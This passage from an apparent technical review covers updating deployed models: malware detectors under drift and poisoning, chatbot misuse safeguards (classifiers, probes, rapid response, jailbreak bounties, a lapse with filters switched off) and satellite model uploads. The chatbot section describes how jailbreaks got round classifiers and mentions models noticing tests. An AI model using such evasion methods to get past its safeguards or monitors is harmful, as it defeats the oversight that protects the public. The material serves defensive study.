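Nearly all these results depend on labels from antivirus products. Kan and colleagues used VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many such products. They counted an app as malware if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out the roughly 9% of apps in between, which probably include many of the hardest cases. If a malicious app evades every product, the test labels it harmless and marks a detector correct for missing it, so the scores are least informative about the most successful attackers.

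The engines' verdicts also change over time. Kan and colleagues cite a finding that VirusTotal's verdicts take about a year to settle, and most of the verdicts they used had had time to settle. A company that retrains every month has to use labels that are only weeks old, some of which are wrong. The results for monthly retraining and active learning are therefore optimistic, because they rely on labels that a defender would not have had until later.

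The dates are approximate too. Researchers rarely know when someone wrote a piece of malware, so they use the date stored in the file or the date when a scanner first received it. Kan and colleagues compared the two for 25,000 apps and found that they always matched. But Kalný and colleagues discarded about 10% of their samples because the dates were inconsistent, and Berruz Chungata and colleagues' data include Android malware dated 2005, three years before the first Android phone went on sale. Errors like these can put future samples into the training data, which time-ordered testing is meant to prevent.

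Most of the evidence is also several years old. The main results use apps from 2014 to 2018 and Windows files from 2019 and 2020, before attackers could use language models to rewrite their code. DRMD's newer apps and EMBER2024 suggest that drift remains a problem, but they don't show whether it has become faster. All of these tests replay stored files. They show that retraining improves accuracy under controlled conditions, which many monitoring studies don't attempt to show, but they don't measure how long an antivirus company takes to deliver an update or how attackers respond to it.

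### When attackers supply the training data

Retraining a detector on new files gives attackers another opportunity to deceive it, because they wrote some of those files. Putting misleading samples into the training data is called poisoning, while disguising a file to deceive a trained model is called evasion.

A defender who retrains on unusual samples may select ones that an attacker planted. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) describes an attack on a defender who retrains on the samples that have drifted furthest from the old data. The attacker finds a small pattern that makes malware pass as harmless, then adds it to harmless programs. Only the altered programs that look most unusual enter the training data. The defender labels them harmless, and the model learns to associate the pattern with harmless software. The attacker can then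 add the pattern to malware. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, because they are all correct, and the model still performs well on files without the pattern.

The damage can last through many updates. Some systems store old examples and train on them again at each update, so the model does not forget earlier threats. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), which concerns attacks on computer networks, points out that one corrupted example in this store affects every later update. Returning to an earlier version of the model would not solve the problem unless the engineers also cleaned the store.

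*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) tested poisoning against a malware detector that regularly takes in new files. The attacker knew only part of how the system worked and made small changes to the list of outside functions each program uses. The poisoned samples significantly reduced the share of malware that the retrained detector caught. A filter made up of several similar models kept most of the legitimate samples and identified up to 95.6% of the poisoned ones, so at least 44 of every 1,000 poisoned samples would still get into the training data.

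Less evidence exists about models that update themselves after every record, with no pause for inspection. In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) tested five such models, which monitor traffic from internet-connected devices. They had trained the models on disguised records as a defence, and evasion lowered accuracy by only 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points. But their attack did not combine changes to several features, and they tested the models on records the models had already learned from. They acknowledge that the result does not prove resilience. They also did not test poisoning, the attack to which constantly updated models are most vulnerable.

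Quick retraining shortens the time during which new malware goes undetected, but it relies on labels that may still change and leaves less time to check where the samples came from. A filter that removes suspicious samples may also remove the first examples of a new malware family, since those look unusual too.

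## Public chatbots: detecting misuse and updating safeguards

Someone who wants a public chatbot's help with a crime has to send each attempt to the company that runs it, whereas a malware writer can test a file against a private copy of a virus scanner before releasing it. A company such as Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, can record those attempts, which developers can't see when people download a model and run it themselves. The company can also replace a safeguard for every user at once, so transferring data and delivering the update add little to the update time. The slow steps are noticing a new attack and then training and testing a filter against it.

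Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompting techniques, called jailbreaks, that get round this training. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a subject. Sharma, Tong and colleagues argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that universal jailbreaks are the main danger where weapons are concerned, because a person without expert knowledge would need detailed answers to many questions and could not tell which answers were wrong.

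### Several layers of monitoring

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company guards against misuse of models that might help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Classifiers check each conversation as it happens and can stop an answer partway through. More powerful classifiers check conversations again afterwards, when speed no longer matters. Contractors search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, and outside testers can earn money by reporting universal jailbreaks. Some customers with a legitimate need can use the models without the real-time classifiers after staff have vetted them.

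Staff also investigate accounts, because a user can spread a project over several weeks and several accounts so that each request looks unremarkable. Anthropic combines automated detection with human review, and can disable a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. In a September report, Anthropic (2026) described groups that had misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 and tried to estimate how much the AI had helped them. Such reports cover only the misuse that the company noticed.

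### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's real-time classifiers are the best-documented safeguard of this kind. They take their name from a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the chatbot may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is on the permitted side and obtaining restricted chemicals is on the forbidden side. Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers in four steps:

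1. Staff write the constitution.
2. A language model without training in refusal writes requests and answers that fall on each side of the line.
3. Other programs multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known styles of jailbreak.
4. Engineers train two classifiers on the results. The input classifier reads the user's request, and the output classifier reads the chatbot's answer.

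After each token (a word or part of a word) that the chatbot writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. It stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

This method avoids the shortage of labels that slows most monitoring. Each example comes with its label because the model wrote it to be harmful or harmless. To cover a new danger, the company's staff can edit the constitution and generate new data. However, the training data contain only the kinds of attack that a person or program has already devised.

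### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system in different ways. For the first, they recruited red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited participated actively. Each participant tried to get the system to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 per report. The programme paid $95,000 in total. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

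A language model graded the answers against a checklist of details taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. But this version of the guarded model also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have offered it to the public.

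The second version was cheaper and much less strict. The researchers tested it on 5,681 machine-generated attacks that used techniques kept out of the training data. It blocked 95% of them, while Claude without classifiers blocked 14%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. In that study, nobody spent thousands of hours attacking this version, so the evidence from human attackers and the evidence of low cost come from two different systems.

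Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to its safeguards report, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four of them answered all eight. Those four took 50 hours each on average, and none took less than about 33. Anthropic later counted one universal jailbreak from its programme. Most successful answers were less detailed than an unguarded model's, but participants moved on once they had a passing score, so they may not have extracted all they could. The company warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and tuned to refuse less, so they might be easier to beat.

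### Why most alarms are false

A refusal rate of 0.38% sounds low, but harmful conversations are far rarer than that. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It produces 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones:

share of alarms that are true = 95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the filter classifies 99.9% of conversations correctly. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing one day's alarms would take about 1,700 hours.

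Now suppose a slower but more accurate classifier checks only the flagged conversations, and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the first filter | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second | about 86 | about 100 |

Nearly half of the remaining alarms are real, and people can read them all in about 31 hours, or four working days. However, the system now misses 14 harmful conversations instead of 5. The company can catch some of these by making the first filter more sensitive, since an unnecessary flag now leads only to a second look.

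The second stage helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. The first stage flagged the 10,000 harmless conversations in the queue because they look harmful, as when a toxicology student asks about poisons. A second classifier that has learned the same patterns will flag most of them again.

The rarity of harmful conversations also makes it almost impossible to measure how many the filter misses. In this example, the first filter passes nearly 10 million conversations, 5 of which are harmful. A reviewer reading these at random would have to read about 2 million to find a harmful one. Estimates of the share of harmful conversations caught therefore come from tests in which the evaluators know which requests are harmful.

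The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. A user who is refused unnecessarily can rephrase the question. But closing an account or telling the police because of an alarm that is 99% likely to be false would be indefensible, so those decisions need the later stages of review.

### A cheaper successor with two stages

Anthropic's next version uses such a cascade. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began by looking for weaknesses in the old version. Its output classifier saw the answer without the request, and attackers had found ways to make each look harmless on its own. These attacks also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks' scores worried the researchers because it suggested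 that attackers could find methods that degrade answers less.

They first replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the old pair. They then put a much cheaper filter, called a linear probe, in front of it. As a chatbot writes each token, it calculates thousands of internal numbers, known as activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability:

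P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chatbot has already calculated a, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Averaging the score over neighbouring tokens prevents one odd word from triggering an alarm.

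If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The researchers found that the probe's judgements differed more from that classifier's than a second separate classifier's did, and a cascade needs such differences between its stages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns Google's models, traces the cascade design to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected most of the negative cases.

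Cunningham and colleagues ran the finished system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Red-teamers attacked the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. The table compares it with three earlier designs. A jailbreak is "serious" if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

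| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The new classifiers add about 1% to the cost of running the chatbot, compared with about a quarter for the old ones, a large saving that is easy to verify. The improvement in refusals is smaller. The new classifiers refused 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the old design when the researchers rebuilt it themselves, though the researchers use the 0.38% of 2025 as their comparison. Under the worked example's assumptions, 0.05% of 10 million conversations is 5,000 refusals a day, at least 4,900 of them mistaken.

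The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker, because serious jailbreaks are so rare. At the old system's rate, red-teamers would have been expected to find three or four in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and the payments also changed between rounds. No participant found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version without the probe, after considerable effort and with automated tools.

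### Turning a few attacks into a new filter

No filter stops every attack, so a company also needs a way to respond when it sees one succeed. Ordinary retraining needs many examples, but a company may have only one or two of a new jailbreak. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed generating more examples. They gave a language model one successful jailbreak, asked it to write others in the same style about different harmful subjects, and trained a filter on the results.

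Their experiment covered six kinds of jailbreak and three chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each kind, the language model turned one observed attack into about 1,000. The researchers mixed these with ordinary requests, used them to retrain a filter (a small model that checks what users type), and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same. Attacks of the same kind then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. To imitate an attacker who adapts, the researchers also wrote a variant of each kind that the filter had not seen. These variants succeeded less than 1/15 as often as before.

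Much of the filter's improvement came from the generated examples. When the filter trained only on the original attacks, repeated many times, about 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over both tests. With 1,000 generated examples of each kind, about 1.3% succeeded. The researchers also had a language model write text-matching rules, which worked well against the original kinds of attack but much less well against the variants.

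The experiment left out the hardest part of the problem, which is recognising a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could do this, and they supplied the examples themselves. They also chose the variants in advance, so no attacker studied the new filter and looked for a way round it. They note that rapid response suits harms that require a long series of answers, because the company then has time to act. It helps little when a single answer can do great damage. Expansion also multiplies mistakes, because if a reviewer wrongly labels one harmless request as an attack, the filter may learn to refuse many others like it.

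### Rapid response in practice

By May 2025, Anthropic's published plans included rapid response. According to its safeguards report, adjusting the classifiers to fix a vulnerability can often take 1 to 10 days, and attacks that expose a fundamental weakness may need new methods that take weeks or months.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it could not check their nationality. Anthropic trained a new classifier, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and the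 model returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, though it gives no figure for that increase. The 99% applies to the technique that Amazon reported, so it does not show how well the classifier would block a variant. The model was unavailable for 19 days, but that period included discussions with the government, so it does not measure update time alone. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it regarded the jailbreak as minor.

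Updates can also loosen a filter. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filter sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that staff had rewritten the constitution to allow more harmless uses and had retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but does not say what share it catches. The change helps users with ordinary medical questions, but without that figure, readers can't tell whether the filter got better at distinguishing those questions from dangerous ones or just became more lenient.

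With many reports coming in, a company must also decide which to fix first. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to use
- how easy it is to find

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, its level is 0 whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have rated highly in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. It would rate 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak can therefore become less urgent as rival models improve, even if the safeguard stays the same. Staff may raise a level if they think the formula underestimates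 the risk, but they may not lower it.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

A filter's score on a benchmark of stored attacks does not predict how often real attackers will succeed. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of the stored attacks. If each new attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The attacker would then reuse the method that worked and perhaps share it. The filter would still score 95% on the benchmark while missing most of the attacks people were sending.

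Real attackers also improve with each failure. Anthropic describes how government testers built an automated system that started with a weak jailbreak and improved it step by step until it was universal. Before Fable 5 launched, government, private and internal teams attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours, and Anthropic reported that none had found a universal jailbreak. But the narrower bypass that led to the model's suspension became known within three days of release. Tests of the chatbot itself are even less reliable if the model detects that it is being tested.

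Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each weakness they report, address part of this problem. Participants adapt, bring methods that the company's staff have not thought of, and can continue testing after release. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons safeguards. It calculated that the top payment came to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours. In 2026, it opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and set up a team to watch the main channels for reports at all hours.

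Bounties also test the whole system and not just the classifier. In the 2025 programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A benchmark of the classifier alone would not have revealed this error. Bounty traffic can also provide a rough measure of the share of successful attackers that monitoring catches, which ordinary traffic can't, because the company knows that bounty users are trying to break the rules. Anthropic planned to run its offline monitoring on this traffic and count how many successful attackers it detected.

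Paid attackers are still an imperfect substitute for real ones. They tend to do what the programme rewards. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to match many items on the checklist. Participants were also told which answers had passed. A real attacker wouldn't get this feedback, so in that respect the test was harder on the safeguards. But someone who could sell a jailbreak for more elsewhere, or who wanted to use it, would have no reason to report it.

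### Eleven months without an alarm

All these tests assume that the classifiers are running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case when they were off. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the platforms these contractors used did not block biological weapons content, because of a setting meant only for internal use. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors did not screen their workers well enough to keep out even unsophisticated attackers.

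The same setting turned off logging of flagged conversations, so no alarm reached a reviewer. Reviewers cannot tell a monitor that is switched off from one that has found nothing. Anthropic later had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, reread every message people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. The review was possible only because the company had kept the raw transcripts. A simpler safeguard would have been to send a known harmful request through every route into the model each day and check that it triggered an alarm.

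### The privacy cost of reading conversations

Rereading 133 million exchanges is also the kind of practice that worries customers, because people tell chatbots about their health, their finances and their employers' secrets. Many businesses therefore pay for zero data retention, under which the AI company deletes each request and answer once it has processed them. This prevents account review, which has to compare conversations from different days and accounts, but real-time classifiers still work because they need only the current conversation.

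With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected because many of them work under rules about who may see their records. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise Anthropic announced in September 2026. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of these records for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords, and send any alarms to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with zero data retention, but without the monitoring across conversations that Anthropic considers necessary.

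OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's conversations, and OpenAI's staff see only the type of activity and its severity. The customer can see the full alert and may share the conversation, for example to appeal against a restriction. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases.

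Both systems make it harder to correct the monitor's mistakes. Most alarms about rare events are false, and a person who reads the conversation can usually tell. If only the customer may read it, the AI company learns whether an alarm was right only when the customer reports back. The company therefore has fewer labels for measuring false positives and fewer real attacks to expand into training data. Both systems also rely on the customer to investigate honestly, which works well against a thief with a stolen password but badly if the customer's own managers are responsible.

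A company that wants only an overall picture of use can collect less data. Anthropic's Clio system, introduced in 2024, has a language model summarise conversations without personal details, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts only groups that include enough different users. Analysts can then notice, without reading anyone's messages, that a new kind of request is spreading. But the minimum group size, which protects users' privacy, also hides a lone attacker whose requests are unlike anyone else's.

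## Satellites and factory machines: updating models over a weak connection

Engineers can reach a satellite only while it passes over a ground station, whereas a chatbot company keeps its model and usage records in its own data centres. *SateLight* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures for satellites in low orbit: four to six contacts a day of about ten minutes each, over an uplink (the link from the ground to the satellite) that carries tens to a few hundred kilobits per second. A link like this lengthens the transfer and delivery parts of the update time. Nobody is trying to deceive the models in this section, so any problems they have come from the connection or from ordinary change.

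Models in orbit go out of date. The survey *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) points out that a fixed model cannot adapt to seasonal changes on the ground, such as growing vegetation or retreating snow, or to faults that differ from one satellite to the next. Many models also fit poorly from the first day, because a new camera has taken no pictures from orbit before launch and engineers have to train on pictures from another satellite.

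### A flood-mapping model retrained after launch

In June 2021 D-Orbit launched a satellite built mainly to carry smaller satellites to their orbits. It also had a computer for experiments, which ran WorldFloods, a program that labels each pixel of an image as cloud, land or water. Rescue teams can wait up to 48 hours for a flood map while the images are downloaded and processed. A satellite that makes the map itself can send down just the outline of the water. Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues (2023), in *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery*, describe how they tested the program and then replaced its model.

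They first ran it on a European Sentinel-2 satellite image that they had loaded before launch. The simplest model took about 15 minutes, and its map almost perfectly matched one made by a copy of the computer on the ground. The match showed that the hardware worked in orbit, but did not show that the map was accurate.

The satellite's own camera was harder. It resembled a webcam, with pixels about a kilometre wide instead of ten metres, and it lacked the infrared bands that make water easy to find. On its images, a model trained on Sentinel-2 produced mostly random noise. Matching the colours of the two cameras did not help, and neither did training on shrunken Sentinel-2 images. The researchers therefore retrained the model on the camera's own pictures:

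1. The satellite's operators downloaded four images of the Earth.
2. The researchers outlined water, land and cloud on them by hand and cut them into 5,048 overlapping tiles.
3. They trained several models on the ground, some from scratch and some starting from the old weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
4. They chose a small network with about 260,000 weights, because each upload had to be under 500 kilobytes. The larger candidates were 16 and 28 times its size.
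5. They sent up the compressed weights. The satellite used them to map an image that the model had not trained on, and sent the map down.

The rest of the software stayed as it was, so the update could not introduce new programming errors.

The researchers trained on three of the four images and tested on the fourth, repeating this until each image had been used for testing. The score was the area that both the model and the human labels marked as water, divided by the area that either marked. The old models scored very low. The retrained ones scored about the same as colour-only models had on Sentinel-2 images, or higher.

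All of that testing took place on the ground. Tiles from one image share the same light and weather, so the test amounts to four cases rather than 5,048. The only evidence from orbit is one map, which the researchers judged by eye to be good overall, with some false water in a corner where the lens darkens the picture. The old model had never worked on this camera, so the update fixed a mismatch that existed at launch and did not test whether retraining can keep up with drift. The researchers also do not report how long the whole cycle took.

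The D-Orbit mission's update was presented as the first to a machine learning payload in orbit. *Learning in Orbit* (2026), however, credits OPS-SAT, a European Space Agency satellite launched in 2019, with the first retraining of an on-board model on live data from its flight. The D-Orbit mission is still an early and unusually well-documented case of the full loop from orbit to ground and back.

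### Retraining without sending the images down

SpIRIT, an Australian satellite about the size of a shoebox, could not send or receive enough data for that loop. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it could send about 1 megabyte a day and receive about 100 kilobytes, shared with other experiments. A full image was 6 to 7 megabytes, so sending one would take about a week. The researchers had trained the satellite's model on Sentinel-2 images to sort images into cloudy and clear, but it got only 42% of 128 images taken by SpIRIT right.

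The researchers left the images on board the satellite and retrained the model there. For each image, the satellite sent down the time, the location and the model's score. The researchers then looked up the cloud cover in weather records at 36 points around that location. If the 36 values were similar, they used the average to label the image. If the values varied widely, the satellite sent a thumbnail and a person labeled it. The researchers picked the ten images on which the model and the weather data disagreed most and sent those labels to the satellite, which used them to retrain the last layer of its network.

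It then classified 20 other images. The old model had got 2 right, and the new one got 19. But 17 of the 20 were cloudy, so a program that always answered "cloudy" would have got 17 right. The old model also did far worse on these 20 than on the full set, which exaggerates the gain. Adjusting how the old model's scores translated into answers, with no retraining, raised its result from 2 to 8. Sixteen of the 20 labels came from weather records, which may be wrong about a particular patch of sky.

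The direction of the change is also puzzling. All ten training labels were "clear", which would normally make a model label more images "clear". Instead, it went from labeling 3 of the 20 images cloudy to labeling 18 cloudy, and the researchers do not explain why. They had planned to run the new model on 98 more images, but the satellite failed first. SpIRIT showed that a satellite can retrain its model with a few kilobytes of data from the ground, but it remains uncertain whether the new model was much better.

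*Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations* (Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to run a satellite mission called Persistence for a year and compare models that are repeatedly retrained with copies frozen soon after launch. The frozen copies are needed because accuracy can rise or fall with the seasons even without updates. Before an upload, a new model has to reach 70% accuracy on labelled images and run on a replica of the satellite's computer. The satellite launched in June 2025, according to Mission Control's *Canada’s Giant Leap for AI in Space*, and in December the company announced that its data would support a NASA demonstration of satellites that direct one another's observations.

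Engineers have also begun to upload models that steer satellites. In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced that it had sent a neural network to a small satellite already in orbit, and that the network had controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit. This is evidence that the delivery and control worked, but not that the network improved on an earlier model. A bad update to a steering model is also more serious than a wrong cloud label, which wastes an image, because a wrong steering command can turn the antenna away from the ground station that would send the repair.

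### Choosing what to send down

A device with a low-bandwidth link usually sends a few cases in full and a summary of the rest. The cases the model is unsure about are a natural choice to send in full, as in active learning for malware detectors. The summary might be a score, an average or an outline. On typical test scenes, the D-Orbit flood outlines were 400 to 800 times smaller than the images.

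A summary can hide the model's mistakes. If a model mistakes a mountain's shadow for a lake, the shadow's outline looks like any other lake's, and the error is visible only in the image. It helps to keep the original images on board for a while so that engineers can request those whose summaries they doubt.

Sending only uncertain cases creates a worse problem, selection bias, because the returned cases differ systematically from the ones that stay behind. Suppose a satellite classifies 10,000 images a month and sends down the 500 its model is least sure about. In April, snow melts across the region and the model starts to make confident mistakes, which are unlikely to be among the 500.

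| | Images | Wrong in March | Wrong in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, all sent down | 500 | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) |
| Confident, none sent down | 9,500 | 190 (2%) | 950 (10%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 340 (3.4%) | 1,100 (11%) |

The error rate has more than tripled, but the engineers see 150 mistakes in 500 images both times. Retraining on those images may not help, because none of them shows the new mistake.

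The remedy is to add a small random sample of the confident cases. If the satellite also sends 200 of those, the engineers can expect to find about 4 errors in March and 20 in April. They then weight each group by its share of all images:

overall error = 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10% = 11%

The weights are needed because uncertain cases are heavily over-represented among the 700 returned images. Pooling the images without weights would give 170 errors, or 24%. With 200 random images, the April estimate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is imprecise but enough to reveal the change.

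Even this is slow on the narrowest links. A SpIRIT thumbnail was about 500 kilobytes, so sending 200 of them would have taken at least 100 days. The satellite sent thumbnails only where the weather records varied, and nobody looked at the images where the records agreed. Twenty random thumbnails from that group, which would have taken ten days to send, would have been enough to show whether those labels were badly wrong.

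### Storing records until the next contact

The device has to store its telemetry between contacts. In a store-and-forward system, it saves each record, sends the waiting records when a link opens, and deletes each one only after the ground confirms its arrival. If the confirmation is lost, the device sends the record again.

Each monitoring record needs a serial number, so that engineers can spot gaps and avoid counting the same error twice. It also needs the time of the event. If a satellite makes 50 errors on Monday and reports them on Thursday, a chart by arrival time shows a sudden failure on Thursday, and the engineers may blame an update from Wednesday.

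Storage can fill up during a long gap, so engineers must decide beforehand what the device will discard. Deleting the oldest records first could erase the start of a fault, which is often the most useful part. Deleting routine records at random keeps some evidence from the whole period. The random sample also needs protection, because keeping only alerts would bring back the selection bias.

### Fitting a new model through the link

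Delivery is a matter of size and speed. Take a model of 4 megabytes and an uplink of 64 kilobits per second. There are eight bits in a byte, so:

upload time = 4,000,000 × 8 / 64,000 = 500 seconds

If the satellite is in range for 8 minutes, or 480 seconds, the upload is 20 seconds too long. A system that can resume an interrupted upload will finish at the next contact, which may be several hours later, but one that has to start again each time will never finish. A patch with only the changed parts, if it is 5% of the full size, takes 25 seconds and leaves most of the pass for other work.

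Ordinary retraining changes almost every weight slightly, so almost the whole file is different. To get such a small patch, engineers have to limit the changes in advance, for instance by retraining only the last layer, as on SpIRIT.

Another way is low-rank adaptation. A layer of a neural network is a large table of weights, W₀. The engineers leave it alone and train two thin tables, B and A, whose product they add to it:

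W = W₀ + BA

A W₀ with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million weights. If B is 1,000 × 5 and A is 5 × 1,000, the engineers send only 10,000 numbers, and the satellite multiplies B by A and adds the result to W₀.

*Resource-Aware Parameter-Efficient Model Adaptation for Onboard High-Dimensional Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant of this on images with 100 to 270 colour bands. The variant sent about 18% of the model's weights on average, and in several tests it did better than retraining all of them. In one test, accuracy was 79.0% without an update, 81.9% after full retraining and 87.4% with the smaller update. The tests ran on the ground, and the new training data came from the same scenes as the old. The results therefore show that a small update can improve a model using more labelled data, but not that it can adapt the model to changed conditions.

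The time saved by sending a small update also depends on the speed of the link. The same researchers measured an average uplink of about 12 megabits per second on a working satellite, much faster than Wen and colleagues' typical range. At that speed, one of their models takes 0.43 seconds to send in full and 0.07 seconds as a small update, a difference nobody would notice. At 64 kilobits per second, the times would be 81 and 14 seconds.

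Software around the model needs updates too. Wen and colleagues' SateLight system compares the old and new versions of a program on the ground and sends only the lines or blocks that differ. For a ship-detection program with about 10% of its code changed, this reduced the upload from 743 megabytes for the complete package to 32 kilobytes, or from eight and a half hours to 1.3 seconds at 200 kilobits per second. Compared with sending only the changed files, which is a fairer baseline, SateLight cut upload time by 57% on average across ten programs. The test changes were edits such as added comments and log messages, however, and retrained weights would not compress nearly as well.

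*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) concludes that links with speeds measured in kilobits per second cannot carry updates to gigabyte-sized models, even when only the differences are sent. A 5% patch to a 1-gigabyte model would take about 13 of the 8-minute passes in the example.

### Checking the update and keeping the old version

A patch works only on the exact file for which the engineers made it. If the satellite has a different version, or if radiation has flipped a bit in its memory, the result is a corrupted model. A careful update guards against this in several steps:

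1. The satellite reports the hash of its current model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one bit gives a different code.
2. The ground sends the patch and the hash that the finished file should have.
3. The satellite applies the patch to a copy, leaves the working model alone, and calculates the hash of the result.
4. If the hashes match, it runs the new model on a few stored images and compares the answers with those from the ground.
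5. It switches to the new model and keeps the old one.

The hash is only 32 bytes in a common format, so the check adds almost nothing to the upload. It shows that the right file arrived, but not whether the model in it is good, so the engineers also need the tests before upload.

A satellite that keeps the old version on board can roll back without another upload. SateLight restores the previous version automatically if an updated program crashes, so the satellite does not have to wait hours for instructions. In a test on a small computer of a kind that has flown in space, restoring an object-detection program took 36 seconds and required 189 megabytes of storage for the old layer. Storing only the reversed edits needed 6.5 kilobytes, but restoring the program took 44 seconds and making the backup took much longer.

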